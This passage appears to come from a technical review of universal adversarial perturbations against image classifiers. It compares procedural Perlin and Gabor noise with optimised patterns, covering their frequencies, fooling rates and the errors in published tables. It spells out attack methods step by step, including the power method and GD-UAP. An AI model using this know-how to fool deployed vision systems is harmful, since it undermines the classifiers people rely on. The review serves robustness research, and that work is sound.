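The waves in Yin and colleagues' main chart are slightly stronger than those in Tsuzuku and Sato's on ImageNet, and four and a half times as strong on CIFAR-10. At these strengths the stripes are plainly visible, though a person can still recognise the picture. Yin and colleagues report that certain waves of norm 15.7 reduce a network's accuracy on ImageNet to below 30%, and that waves of norm 24 (an amplitude of about 39) can reduce it to below 10%.

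The range of frequencies differs too. The main ImageNet chart covers only waves of up to 31 cycles across or down the image, or 0.14 cycles per pixel, where the maximum is 0.5, so "all but the lowest frequencies" means most of the low end of the full range. Yin and colleagues also charted the full range at a norm of 40 and found error rates of at least 95% in a large area around the low-frequency centre. The two studies therefore largely agree on ImageNet.

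Networks may react to so many frequencies because many of them help with classification. Yin and colleagues trained networks on heavily filtered ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was above 30% when only blobs of colour remained, and reached 50% with only high-frequency detail that people can barely see.

### What a heat map depends on

A wave's strength affects the overall error, and very strong waves also hide the differences between frequencies. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis, 2022) tested waves of four strengths on a CIFAR-10 network that mislabels 5.7% of clean images.

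| Norm | Amplitude out of 255 | Average error over all waves | Error under the worst wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 24% | 83% |
| 2 | 23 | 46% | 88% |
| 3 | 34 | 60% | 90% |
| 4 | 45 | 68% | 90% |

At a norm of 1, the worst wave does far more damage than the average one. At a norm of 4, the average wave does three-quarters as much damage as the worst. Some waves have by then reached the ceiling of about 90% error, the rate for random guessing among ten categories, so a heat map no longer shows which of them are more harmful.

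The damage also depends on the colours of the waves. Yin and colleagues flip each wave at random in each colour channel, so red may become lighter where green becomes darker. Three-quarters of the combinations give coloured stripes, and the rest grey ones. Tsuzuku and Sato always add the same wave to all three channels, which gives grey stripes. When Soklaski and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR images, grey waves did more damage at high frequencies, and randomly flipped waves did more at middle and low frequencies.

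A network can therefore look robust on one kind of chart and weak on the other. Soklaski and colleagues found this in a network trained with AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of each training image. The network seemed fairly robust to randomly flipped waves, but grey high-frequency waves of norm 2 caused error rates of about 80%. The chart for grey waves is the better guide to robustness against Perlin and Gabor patterns that change all three colours equally.

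The frequencies that disturb a classifier most also depend on its training images. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, used heat maps to show the frequency sensitivity of ResNet-18 networks trained on several datasets. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks were sensitive to both low and high frequencies, while the Tiny ImageNet network was sensitive mainly to low ones.

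*A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) offers a possible reason. It derives the waves that a simple convolutional network responds to from the statistics of the network's training images. These waves form a ring on the chart when the training images are artificial fractals and a diamond when they are real images.

Image size also makes it harder to apply results from CIFAR to larger photographs. The finest stripes that fit into a CIFAR image complete 16 cycles across its 32 pixels. Across 224 pixels, 16 cycles is only 0.07 cycles per pixel, which is quite coarse. Small images are still common in this kind of test. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026), for instance, reports heat maps for CIFAR-10 and robustness results on larger images, but leaves a Fourier analysis of the larger images to future work.

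Finally, training can change which frequencies disturb a network most. Yin and colleagues tested adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation, which adds random pixel noise to the training images. On CIFAR-10, both made the network much more robust to high frequencies but less robust to the very lowest. Under noise that contained only the lowest frequencies, a network trained without either method made fewer than half as many errors as the other two. Gaussian augmentation caused a similar shift on ImageNet. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily because photographs contain so little of them, but that it would lose most of the picture if it ignored low frequencies.

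*FastDINOv2* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports related shifts in a vision transformer that learns from unlabelled images. Using downsampled images for the first three-quarters of training raised the model's accuracy on low-contrast images from 51% to 55%, but lowered its accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32% to 30%. In a separate comparison, adding patches of noise to the training images raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 22% to 49%.

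### Perturbations made for one image

Several studies conclude that networks are most vulnerable to high frequencies, which seems to contradict the ImageNet heat maps. But most of these studies let an algorithm with access to the model compute the best perturbation for each image, then examine its frequencies, whereas the heat maps show how much damage each fixed wave does across many images.

In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked CLIP, a model that matches images to text, with perturbations computed for individual images and each restricted to a band of frequencies. Middle and high frequencies changed the model's internal representation of an image far more than low ones did. A low-frequency attack needed a perturbation budget of 16 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack with a budget of 2.

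The two kinds of result can both be true. Only about 6% of the waves in a 224 by 224 image have fewer than 30 cycles, so an algorithm has far more waves to combine at higher frequencies, and it can fit the combination to the image. A fixed wave can't be adjusted this way, so high-frequency stripes may be useful for attacking one image but poor as universal perturbations.

Even in perturbations made for individual images, high frequencies don't always dominate. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) reports that the frequencies of these perturbations closely match those the model is sensitive to, which vary with the dataset, training method and architecture. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found that perturbations for the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on ImageNet contained less high-frequency energy than those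 for a comparable CIFAR-10 model, and that middle frequencies were prominent.

### The frequencies people use

People recognise objects using a much narrower range of frequencies than networks do. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) had 14 people and 76 networks sort grey, low-contrast photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear", "bicycle" and "oven". They added noise one octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest. For each of seven octaves, they found the noise strength at which accuracy dropped to 50%, then fitted a bell curve to the results.

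That curve was 1.0 octave wide for people. Noise hindered them most between 28 and 56 cycles per image, or 0.125 to 0.25 cycles per pixel in an image 224 pixels wide. The networks' curves were 2.3 to 6.0 octaves wide, so the highest frequency in a network's band was 5 to 63 times the lowest. These bands extended both above and below the human one.

This helps explain how a pattern can disrupt a network without preventing a person from recognising the picture. Stripes with ten cycles across the image lie well below the human band but within the range to which many networks are sensitive. A person may still see the stripes easily without being hindered by them.

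*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that can discuss images detect faint noise of different frequencies, by asking them whether a pattern was present. People detect such patterns best at 4 to 6 cycles per degree of vision, or 16 to 24 cycles across the test images. Some models had sensitivity curves shaped roughly like the human one, with correlations of up to 0.86, but none matched both the shape and the height of the human curve. The models' answers also changed with the wording of the question, so the test partly measures how they handle language.

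Subramanian and colleagues found that adversarial training widened the networks' bands further, even though it made them more robust to attack. This can be reconciled with Yin and colleagues' finding that adversarial training protects against high frequencies. The width is measured at half the curve's own height, so a network can have a wider band and still make fewer errors at most frequencies.

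Subramanian and colleagues also suggested that networks with narrower, more human-like bands might be more robust. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They started with networks trained to imitate activity in the human visual system. The more these networks relied on the human band, the better they resisted attack, with a correlation of 0.98.

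They then trained other networks to favour the human band directly. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the positions of all waves outside the band, which destroyed the shapes those waves formed. The networks came to rely more on the human band but became less robust, and scrambling 50% of the images reduced robustness more than scrambling 30%. Training networks to favour low frequencies improved robustness slightly at best. These tests used white-box attacks on individual images, so fixed waves might give a different result. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that people resist such attacks simply because they use the right frequencies.

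## Are the most effective Perlin and Gabor patterns low-frequency?

The most effective Gabor patterns are low-frequency, but the most effective Perlin patterns are not. Co and colleagues compared the parameters of random patterns with their universal evasion rates, and found that broad stripes worked best for Gabor noise and thin bands worked best for Perlin noise.

For Gabor noise, the correlation between the stripes' wavelength and the evasion rate was at least 0.52 on all five networks and reached 0.90 on the adversarially trained one. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. For Perlin noise, the evasion rate was positively correlated with the sine frequency on the networks without adversarial training, and a higher sine frequency means thinner bands.

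The most effective Gabor patterns are low-frequency, but Perlin noise, the stronger attack of the two, works best at high frequencies. A median filter, which smooths away fine detail, also weakened Perlin patterns more than Gabor patterns.

### Edge frequency

Co and colleagues use "low-frequency" to mean a low edge frequency. In an early version of the paper, they chose the parameter ranges by eye, keeping those that gave noticeable edges or curves and excluding images that were entirely smooth or very noisy. That experiment therefore did not test the smoothest patterns.

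A pattern can have a lower edge frequency than another and still contain more high-frequency energy. For example, crisp bars 40 pixels wide have fewer edges than soft waves whose light and dark bands are 15 pixels wide. But about 10% of the bars' energy lies above 0.05 cycles per pixel, because sharp edges contain high-frequency components. All of the soft waves' energy is at 0.033 cycles per pixel.

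### From sine frequency to spatial frequency

The sine frequency φ isn't a spatial frequency either, but it can be converted into one. The value of a Perlin pattern is sin(2πφS), where S is the smooth noise. Over a short step of d pixels straight uphill, S rises by its slope times d, so the sine completes φ × slope × d cycles. Dividing by d gives

local frequency = φ × slope of S, in cycles per pixel.

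In a single layer with cells λ pixels wide, the slope is 1/λ at the grid points. Elsewhere it depends on the directions of the surrounding arrows. Over all possible arrows, the root-mean-square slope is 1.03/λ at the centre of a cell and 0.66/λ halfway along an edge, so 1/λ is a reasonable typical value. With cells 60 pixels wide, the typical frequencies are as follows.

| Sine frequency | Cycles per pixel | Length of one cycle |
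|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.083 | 12 pixels |
| 15 | 0.25 | 4 pixels |
| 30 | 0.5 | 2 pixels |
| 36 | 0.6 | 1.7 pixels |

The last row shows the setting that Yan and colleagues used, which exceeds the limit of 0.5 cycles per pixel. At whole pixels, a wave of 0.6 cycles per pixel looks exactly like one of 0.4, so raising the sine frequency beyond the limit can make the visible stripes broader.

Every Perlin pattern also has broader bands where the noise is flatter, so the sine frequency sets only the upper end of a wide mix of frequencies.

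Adding octaves, which are finer layers of noise, makes the noise steeper. If each layer has half the weight of the one before, all layers contribute equally to the slope, and four layers are typically about twice as steep as one. If the layers have equal weights, as in the printed formula, four are about nine times as steep. With a sine frequency of 5 and cells of 60 pixels, the typical frequency would rise from 0.083 to 0.17 with halving weights, or to 0.77 with equal weights.

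These frequency estimates depend on how the program scales the noise before applying the sine. A single layer can range from about −0.71 to 0.71. If the program rescales that range to 0 to 1, the frequencies are up to 30% lower than the formula gives. If it rescales the range to −1 to 1, they are at least 40% higher.

The real bands are probably broader than the formula implies. If Co and colleagues drew both the cell width and the sine frequency uniformly from the full allowed range, up to the image's side length, the formula puts three in four patterns above 0.5 cycles per pixel, where they would look more like static than bands. Yet most of the patterns fooled classifiers on far more photographs than random pixel noise did.

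### Five effective Perlin patterns

The early version of the paper lists the parameters of five of the most effective of 100 random patterns. The frequencies below come from the formula and are for the coarsest layer of noise only. The last two columns give universal evasion rates on Inception v3 and the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2.

| Cell size, pixels | Octaves | Sine frequency | Cycles per pixel, across and down | Inception v3 | Adversarially trained |
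|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 × 76 | 1 | 30.0 | 0.43, 0.40 | 54.5% | 39.9% |
| 64 × 76 | 3 | 29.6 | 0.46, 0.39 | 58.1% | 39.6% |
| 46 × 56 | 3 | 23.5 | 0.51, 0.42 | 58.0% | 37.5% |
| 28 × 22 | 2 | 15.8 | 0.56, 0.71 | 58.2% | 34.5% |
| 81 × 46 | 1 | 31.5 | 0.39, 0.69 | 57.0% | 39.2% |

Four of the five patterns have a sine frequency in the upper half of the permitted range of 6 to 32, but they also have fairly large cells. The pattern with the lowest sine frequency has the smallest cells and, by this estimate, the thinnest bands. So we can infer little about band width from a correlation with sine frequency alone.

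Of the five patterns, the one with the thinnest bands was the most effective on Inception v3 and the least effective on the adversarially trained network. This fits the heat-map finding that adversarial training protects mainly against high frequencies, though five patterns are too few to establish a trend.

The absolute values are less reliable. At the extremes of the permitted ranges, the formula gives 1.6 cycles per pixel, which should produce the kind of very noisy image that Co and colleagues meant to exclude. This is another sign that their program drew broader bands than the formula implies.

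### What the correlations can hide

A correlation measures how well a straight line fits. If evasion peaks at some middle frequency, the correlation can be positive, negative or zero, depending on where most of the random patterns fall relative to the peak.

The stated parameter ranges suggest that most Gabor patterns are coarse. If their wavelengths are drawn uniformly up to 299 pixels, half of the patterns have fewer than two cycles across the image, and fewer than 3% have a wavelength under 8 pixels. The correlation would then mostly compare broad stripes with even broader ones. This weakens one possible way to reconcile the two families, which is that both might work best at the same middle frequency, with most Gabor patterns too fine and most Perlin patterns too coarse.

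The wavelengths probably didn't vary this much. If the longer paper used patches 23 pixels wide, as the workshop paper did, a wave much longer than 100 pixels would be nearly flat across a patch, and lengthening it further would barely change the texture. The evasion rate would then stay about the same over the upper two-thirds of the range. A relationship of that shape can't have a correlation above 0.84, but the correlation for the adversarially trained network was 0.90. So either the patches were larger or the range of wavelengths was narrower, and without knowing which, we can't tell what spatial frequency the best Gabor patterns had.

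A correlation also doesn't measure the size of an effect. On the network where it is 0.52, a linear fit on wavelength accounts for only 27% of the variation in evasion rates, so the other three parameters could explain much of the rest. On the adversarially trained network, the fit accounts for 81%, but that network is the hardest of the five to fool.

Tang and colleagues found signs that the relationship isn't linear. When they searched for a Perlin pattern to fool a network on each image, the successful sine frequencies clustered around 7, 17 and 26, and the successful cell widths around 2.5 and 40 pixels. These clusters may be partly an artefact of the search, which could stop at the first success and retry patterns that had worked before. A few successful patterns might therefore account for many of the points.

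In one test, Tang and colleagues combined the smaller cell width, 2.5 pixels, with a sine frequency of 40. The formula gives 16 cycles per pixel for that setting, so any stripes in the image have no simple relation to these parameters.

### The best Gabor patterns in the workshop paper

The workshop paper gives clearer evidence because its Gabor patterns have one direction and a known range of wavelengths, from 1.5 to 9 pixels. Co and colleagues found that the fool ratio hardly depended on the width of the Gaussian or the direction of the stripes. On Inception v3, the fool ratio correlated weakly with wavelength, and ResNet-50's sensitivity to the noise seemed unrelated to wavelength.

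They did find that very thin stripes worked less well than average, and they put the threshold at λ = 0.3. No pattern in the experiment had a wavelength that short, so they had probably rescaled the parameter. The threshold is 2.7 pixels if 0.3 is a fraction of the largest value, or 3.75 pixels if the scale runs from 0 at the smallest value to 1 at the largest.

The appendix shows five of the strongest patterns and their parameters. The frequencies here are simply one divided by the wavelength.

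| Network | Wavelength, pixels | Cycles per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 2.93 | 0.34 |
| Inception v3 | 3.12 | 0.32 |
| ResNet-50 | 3.46 | 0.29 |
| ResNet-50 | 8.45 | 0.12 |
| VGG-19 | 4.86 | 0.21 |

None of these frequencies is low. On an image 299 pixels wide, the first pattern has about 100 cycles. Its Gaussian is wide enough to keep most of the energy within about 0.03 cycles per pixel of the stated frequency, at least before variance normalisation. All five patterns have stripes within about 32 degrees of horizontal, but that may be chance, since Co and colleagues saw no overall effect of direction.

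The experiment tested no frequencies below 0.11 cycles per pixel (a wavelength of 9 pixels), so it can't show that lower frequencies work less well. The longer paper allowed much longer wavelengths, which may be why it found a stronger correlation with wavelength, but it also used a larger budget, patterns with several directions and a different measure of success.

### Sharp edges

Clipping adds more high-frequency energy the further the program scales the pattern up first. If a program scales a sine wave to peak at twice the budget and then clips it, about 5% of the clipped wave's energy is at higher frequencies. This share rises to 19% if the program amplifies the wave so much that only two levels remain after clipping.

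Song and colleagues used this extreme version in their attack on YOLOv5, keeping only the sign of the Perlin noise so that each pixel became lighter or darker by the full perturbation budget. Their pattern has the sharpest edges possible, however wide its bands are.

With thin stripes, sharp edges can even add low frequencies. Hard-edged stripes at 0.3 cycles per pixel also contain a wave at three times that frequency, 0.9, which holds about 9% of the energy. Pixels can't represent 0.9 cycles per pixel, so this wave appears at 0.1 instead. A pattern with many edges can therefore disturb a network partly through a low-frequency wave that its edge frequency doesn't indicate.

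### Low compared with what?

White noise (random pixel noise) has only 5% of its energy below 0.125 cycles per pixel and 20% below 0.25. A Gabor pattern with a wavelength of 8 pixels has most of its energy near 0.125, so it is clearly low-frequency by comparison. Even the 3-pixel stripes that work so well on Inception v3 have a lower frequency than nearly two-thirds of the energy in white noise.

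But this standard is so loose that many weak patterns also meet it. The same Gabor patterns are high-frequency compared with photographs, whose energy is concentrated in the very lowest frequencies. In the early version of their paper, Co and colleagues themselves described adversarial examples as tending to be high-frequency noise.

Effective patterns seem to be coarser than white noise and often lie in the middle band, roughly 0.1 to 0.35 cycles per pixel for the Gabor patterns with known wavelengths. The evidence doesn't single out the lowest frequencies, except perhaps on adversarially trained networks. This is consistent with the heat maps, where ordinary networks are fairly robust to the lowest-frequency waves.

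Simplex noise provides the closest test of a truly low-frequency texture. With the 40-pixel grid that Yan and colleagues used, nearly all of its energy should be below 0.05 cycles per pixel. But their two experiments on Inception v3 gave conflicting results on whether it does much more damage than ordinary random noise. The grid spacing affected the result on ImageNet but hardly on CIFAR-10. If their program scaled the noise up before clipping it, the smooth blobs would have gained sharp edges, so even the stronger Inception v3 result may not be due to low frequencies alone.

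### Measuring the spectrum

Researchers could avoid this guesswork by measuring the finished patterns. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes a suitable method and applies it to perturbations from other attacks. The method takes the two-dimensional Fourier transform of each colour channel, squares the size of each wave to get its power, and averages the power over rings of equal frequency. It also totals the energy in a few broad frequency bands. The paper's own attack, which shapes its perturbations through the decoder of an image-generating model, puts most of the energy near zero frequency, while attacks that adjust pixels directly spread theirs to higher frequencies.

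Nobody seems to have published such a spectrum for the Perlin or Gabor patterns used as attacks. It would need to cover weak patterns as well as strong ones, because a spectrum of only the strongest could just reflect the parameter ranges. It should also be measured after scaling and clipping, so that it includes the sharp edges. Plotting each pattern's evasion rate against its average frequency would show whether effectiveness peaks in the middle band, and whether Perlin and Gabor noise peak at the same frequency.

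## How do procedural patterns compare with optimised universal perturbations?

An optimised universal perturbation does more damage than procedural noise if the attacker computes it from the weights of the network under attack. On VGG-19, the strongest one changes 94% of labels with a budget of 10, while a typical random Gabor pattern changes 55.5% with a budget of 12. Without those weights, the attacker has to compute the perturbation on another network and hope that it transfers, and procedural noise then often does about as well or better.

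### Building a pattern from photographs

The method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues assembles one pattern, v, from many small pushes. It starts with v = 0 and works through a set of photographs, taking these steps for each photograph x:

1. It checks whether adding v already changes the label of x. If so, it goes on to the next photograph.
2. If not, it computes the smallest extra perturbation, Δv, that moves x + v across the nearest border between two labels.
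3. It adds Δv to v and clips the result to the budget.

The second step uses DeepFool, an earlier attack on single images. DeepFool treats the borders around an image as flat, steps to the nearest one and repeats until the label changes. A push that works for one image can undo an earlier push, so the method passes through the set repeatedly until v changes enough of the labels.

The order of the photographs affects the resulting pattern. Five random orders gave five different patterns for GoogLeNet. They look similar, but no two scored above 0.1 on a scale where identical patterns score 1 and unrelated ones score 0.

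The method also needs many photographs of the right kind. With 10,000 ImageNet photographs it changed 79% of GoogLeNet's labels, but with 500 it changed little more than 30%. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu, 2018) reports that the method changed only 28% of labels with 10,000 photographs from Places-205, a collection of scenes. With images of random noise it changed 10.6%, about the same as a random perturbation.

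Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) later made the procedure simpler and stronger in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography* by replacing DeepFool with ordinary gradient steps. They average the gradient over a batch of photographs, adjust the pattern to lower the network's confidence in the correct labels, and then clip the pattern. This method produced the pattern that changes 94% of VGG-19's labels.

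### Patterns computed without photographs

Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, dispensed with training photographs. They feed the perturbation into the network on its own and adjust it to produce strong activations in every convolutional layer. The idea is that spurious activations in one layer will mislead the filters in the next. The quantity to minimise is

loss = −log(a₁ × a₂ × … × a_K),

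where a₁ to a_K are the mean activations in the K layers. Because of the logarithm, doubling a weak layer's activation lowers the loss as much as doubling a strong layer's, so the search can't succeed by exciting one layer alone.

Mopuri and colleagues refined this method into GD-UAP. They replaced the mean activation with the L2 norm, which gives more weight to strong activations. Once most pixel values have reached the limit of ±10, clipping cancels any further increase, so their program halves every value in the pattern. This keeps the pattern's shape and leaves room for more changes.

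GD-UAP can also use information about the images it will be applied to. A pattern's values lie between −10 and 10, but an attack adds it to a photograph whose values run from 0 to 255. Mopuri and colleagues therefore tried adding the pattern to random noise with the same average and range as photographs. On VGG-19, this raised the fool ratio from 41% to 65%. Using real training photographs instead raised it to 76%.

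The basic version still uses some data, because it decides when to stop by testing on 1,000 photographs from an unrelated collection. It doesn't use labels, so it also works on other tasks. In a network that assigns every pixel of a scene to a category, a version that used training photographs cut the average overlap between the predicted and true regions from 46% to 8%, while random noise barely changed it.

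### The singular vector method

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, also attack the inside of the network, but they choose a single layer. Let f(x) be that layer's activations for a photograph x. For a small perturbation v,

f(x + v) − f(x) ≈ J(x)v.

J(x) is the Jacobian, a matrix that contains the slope of every activation with respect to every pixel value. The method looks for the v that maximises the total change over a batch of photographs,

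Σ ‖J(x)v‖_q^q, subject to ‖v‖_∞ = 10.

The first expression raises the size of each activation's change to the power q and adds up the results. Khrulkov and Oseledets mostly used q = 10, so the largest changes dominate the sum. The condition sets the largest change to any pixel value at 10.

The solution is a generalised singular vector of the stacked Jacobians. For a plain convolution, the ordinary singular vectors are waves. But a trained network's Jacobian also depends on its activation functions and the photograph, so the attacker has to compute the solution numerically.

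The power method does this by repeating four operations:

1. Multiply v by J to get the change in each activation.
2. Raise the size of each change to the power q − 1 and keep its sign.
3. Multiply the result by the transpose of J, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the total.
4. Set each pixel value of v to +10 or −10 accordingly.

Suppose, for example, that there are two pixel values, the limit is 1, q = 2, and the rows of J are (3, −1) and (1, 2). Starting from v = (1, 0), the activations change by (3, 1). Multiplying by the transpose gives (10, −1), so the new v is (1, −1). Another round gives (11, −6), which has the same signs, so the method stops with a sum of squared changes of 17. If it had started from (1, 1), it would have stopped there at once with a sum of only 13, so it finds a good pattern but not always the best one.

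For one early layer of VGG-19 and 64 photographs, the full matrix would take about 30 terabytes to store. The method never stores it, because standard deep-learning software can compute the two products directly. Computing a pattern that changed about 60% of VGG-19's labels took roughly a minute on one graphics card. In the same tests, the DeepFool-based method took about ten minutes with 128 photographs, and its pattern changed roughly 20% of the labels.

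The choice of layer strongly affects how many labels change. Patterns for the second pooling layer of VGG-19 changed 60% of the network's labels, while patterns for the next layer changed 33%. Khrulkov and Oseledets found that layers near the input generally gave better results. A larger change in the chosen layer doesn't guarantee that more labels change, as the pattern for the pooling layer produced the smallest activation change of the four VGG-19 layers they list.

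### Do the patterns look alike?

Co and colleagues judge that, of the white-box perturbations, those from the singular vector method look most like procedural noise. Their workshop paper shows singular vector patterns for the early layers of VGG-19 beside Gabor noise, and both consist of fine, regular bands.

A plausible reason for this is that the early layers of a network trained on photographs contain many filters that resemble Gabor kernels, and a pattern that activates such filters will tend to have similar stripes. Khrulkov and Oseledets noticed that their patterns closely resemble published pictures of what activates an edge-detecting layer in GoogLeNet. Co and colleagues suggest that Gabor noise is a simple collection of these low-level features and Perlin noise a more complex mixture, which might explain why Perlin noise is the stronger attack.

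The resemblance is only a visual impression. Comparing the patterns pixel by pixel wouldn't confirm it or rule it out, because even the five GoogLeNet patterns, which one method produced for the same network, hardly match at that level. A better test would compare the patterns' frequencies, or the activations they cause in the early layers.

Singular vector patterns also differ clearly from procedural ones. The fourth step of the power method sets every colour value to one of two levels, so singular vector patterns have hard edges and use the full budget everywhere. They can also raise red while lowering green, which a grey Perlin or Gabor pattern can't do.

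### Two accounts of the spectrum

Researchers disagree about the frequencies of optimised perturbations. Tsuzuku and Sato found that six patterns published by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, one for each network, were strong at low and middle frequencies. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues conclude instead that universal perturbations are "a strictly high-frequency (HF) phenomenon".

Part of the disagreement comes from how the two papers measure frequency. Tsuzuku and Sato compared charts of the Fourier transforms by eye. Zhang and colleagues calculated the entropy of the Fourier transform, which is high when a pattern's energy is spread over many waves and low when a few waves hold most of it. Photographs have low entropy because their energy is concentrated in the lowest frequencies, so a pattern with high entropy must contain more of the higher ones. But entropy doesn't show which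 frequencies hold the energy. A single sine wave has very low entropy however broad or fine its stripes are. A pattern that spreads its energy across the middle frequencies could therefore count as high-frequency by this measure and still match Tsuzuku and Sato's description.

The patterns may differ too, since one set came from DeepFool and the other from gradient steps. Zhang and colleagues also computed perturbations with the low frequencies filtered out. These changed 90% of VGG-19's labels, compared with 94% without the filter, and 78% of ResNet-152's, compared with 87%. An optimised pattern can evidently change most labels without low frequencies, although the result depends on the filter's cutoff.

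In another test, they extracted one band of frequencies from an image, scaled it to a fixed strength and added it to a photograph. The higher the band, the more it determined the network's output. This seems to contradict the ImageNet heat maps, where the finest stripes do little harm, but each point on a heat map represents one wave, while a band taken from an image contains many waves that line up to form edges and textures.

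Among the Gabor patterns with known wavelengths, those that worked best are mostly in the middle frequency band, which fits Tsuzuku and Sato's account. Perlin patterns contain too wide a mix of frequencies to support either account unless their spectra are measured.

### Strength when the attacker has the weights

The following results are all fool ratios on VGG-19 with a budget of 10, and the attacker computes each pattern on VGG-19 itself.

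| Pattern | Images used to compute it | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | None | 8.4% |
| GD-UAP | None | 40.7% |
| Fast Feature Fool | None | 43.6% |
| Singular vector | 64 photographs | 60% |
| GD-UAP | Random noise in the range of photographs | 64.7% |
| GD-UAP | Training photographs | 75.5% |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | 10,000 training photographs | 77.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | Training photographs | 94.4% |

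Mopuri and colleagues give 80.8% instead of 77.8% for the DeepFool-based pattern on VGG-19, apparently because of a copying error. On the photographs used to compute the patterns, the original paper reports 78.5% for VGG-16, 77.8% for VGG-19 and 80.8% for GoogLeNet. Mopuri and colleagues print the same numbers in the same order but label them GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19.

The median Gabor pattern in the workshop paper changed 55.5% of VGG-19's labels, and the best ten changed about 70%. This is more than either method achieved without images and close to the singular vector result, even though the attacker needs neither weights nor photographs. Some of the difference comes from the larger budget, which was 12 rather than 10. On VGG-16, the fooling rate of Tsuzuku and Sato's sine wave rose by about 27 percentage points when they raised the budget from 10 to 20, so an extra 2 might add around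 five points.

### Strength without the weights

Attackers who can't see the network under attack would have to compute an optimised pattern on another one. DeepFool-based patterns from four other networks changed 40% to 46% of VGG-19's labels, while one from VGG-16, which has almost the same design, changed 73%. GD-UAP patterns made with random noise images changed 27% to 51%, and the one from VGG-16 changed 56%. A random Gabor pattern is therefore competitive unless the attacker has a network very similar to the one under attack.

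Tsuzuku and Sato compared the two kinds of pattern directly at a budget of 10. For each of their four networks, they used the published DeepFool-based pattern that worked best. These patterns changed 46% to 65% of labels, compared with 35% to 50% for their single sine wave and 40% to 53% for the sharp-edged version. The optimised patterns changed more labels on every network, but on GoogLeNet the difference from the sharp-edged version was only 1.4 percentage points. The comparison slightly favours the optimised patterns, because they could differ between networks while the wave was the same for all four.

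Yan and colleagues reached the opposite result with Simplex and Worley noise, which they found stronger than the optimised perturbations on VGG-19 at a budget of about 10. Their figures are universal evasion rates, while the last column of the table gives the fool ratios that each method's inventors reported for the same combination of networks.

| Pattern | Computed on | Images used | Error in Yan and colleagues' test | Labels changed in the original paper |
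|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | GoogLeNet | Training photographs | 39.9% | 39.8% |
| Fast Feature Fool | VGG-19 | None | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Fast Feature Fool | GoogLeNet | None | 50.5% | 40.2% |
| GD-UAP | VGG-19 | None | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| GD-UAP | GoogLeNet | Random noise | 51.3% | 37.9% |
| GD-UAP | ResNet-152 | Random noise | 43.9% | 26.5% |
| Simplex, four-dimensional | – | None | 55.2% | – |
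| Worley, 100 points | – | None | 56.0% | – |

The strongest optimised pattern in the full comparison is a GD-UAP pattern from VGG-F, at 54.3%. Simplex and Worley noise both score higher, but three things weaken the conclusion that they are stronger in general.

The test leaves out the strongest competitors. Yan and colleagues computed only the two image-free patterns on VGG-19 itself. Their DeepFool-based pattern comes from GoogLeNet, although the version computed on VGG-19 changes 77.8% of labels. Worley noise almost certainly changes fewer than 56%, because the share of labels it changes could exceed its error rate only if it corrected more of the network's mistakes than it left unchanged.

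The 39.9% for the DeepFool-based pattern also looks too low. In the other rows, the error is 7 to 17 percentage points higher than the original fool ratio, as expected when the error includes mistakes the network makes without the perturbation, but in this row the two figures are almost equal. With the usual gap, the error would be between 47% and 57%, about as high as for Simplex and Worley noise.

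Two pairs of GD-UAP results are identical to four decimal places. The pattern computed on VGG-19 without images has the same error as one computed on GoogLeNet with training photographs, and a VGG-16 result similarly matches a GoogLeNet result. At least one figure in each pair is probably a copying error.

The comparison does support the claim that a texture drawn without any model can match a pattern optimised on an unrelated network. Perturbations made for single images transfer even less well. Yan and colleagues computed such perturbations on Inception v3 using three standard methods and a budget of about 12. The perturbations fooled Inception v3 on around 90% of photographs, but VGG-19's error was only 29% to 40%. VGG-19's error is about 29% without any perturbation, so the weakest of the three methods had almost no effect on it.

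### The wrong labels

Most procedural patterns cause errors spread across many labels, with no single wrong label covering more than about a tenth of the photographs. The bias can still be strong, because with 1,000 categories, a label that covers 9% of photographs would be about 90 times as common as it should be.

The "window screen" Gabor pattern goes much further, since Inception v3 gave that label to about 23% of all photographs. Co and colleagues think an attacker could use such patterns, or Perlin noise's bias towards "brain coral", to target a particular label, but only one of the few that happen to match a texture.

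Optimised perturbations can favour a few labels more consistently than procedural patterns do. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added the pattern computed for GoogLeNet to images and recorded the wrong label that most images in each category received. The categories fell into separate groups, and nearly all the categories in a group led to the same label. The researchers call these labels "dominant" and suggest that they occupy large regions of the space of possible images. The optimised pattern leads to these labels because they are easy to reach from many photographs, even though the method doesn't target them.

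Optimisation is far more effective than procedural noise when the attacker chooses a target label. Zhang and colleagues computed patterns with a budget of 10 that made five networks label 69% to 82% of photographs "red panda".

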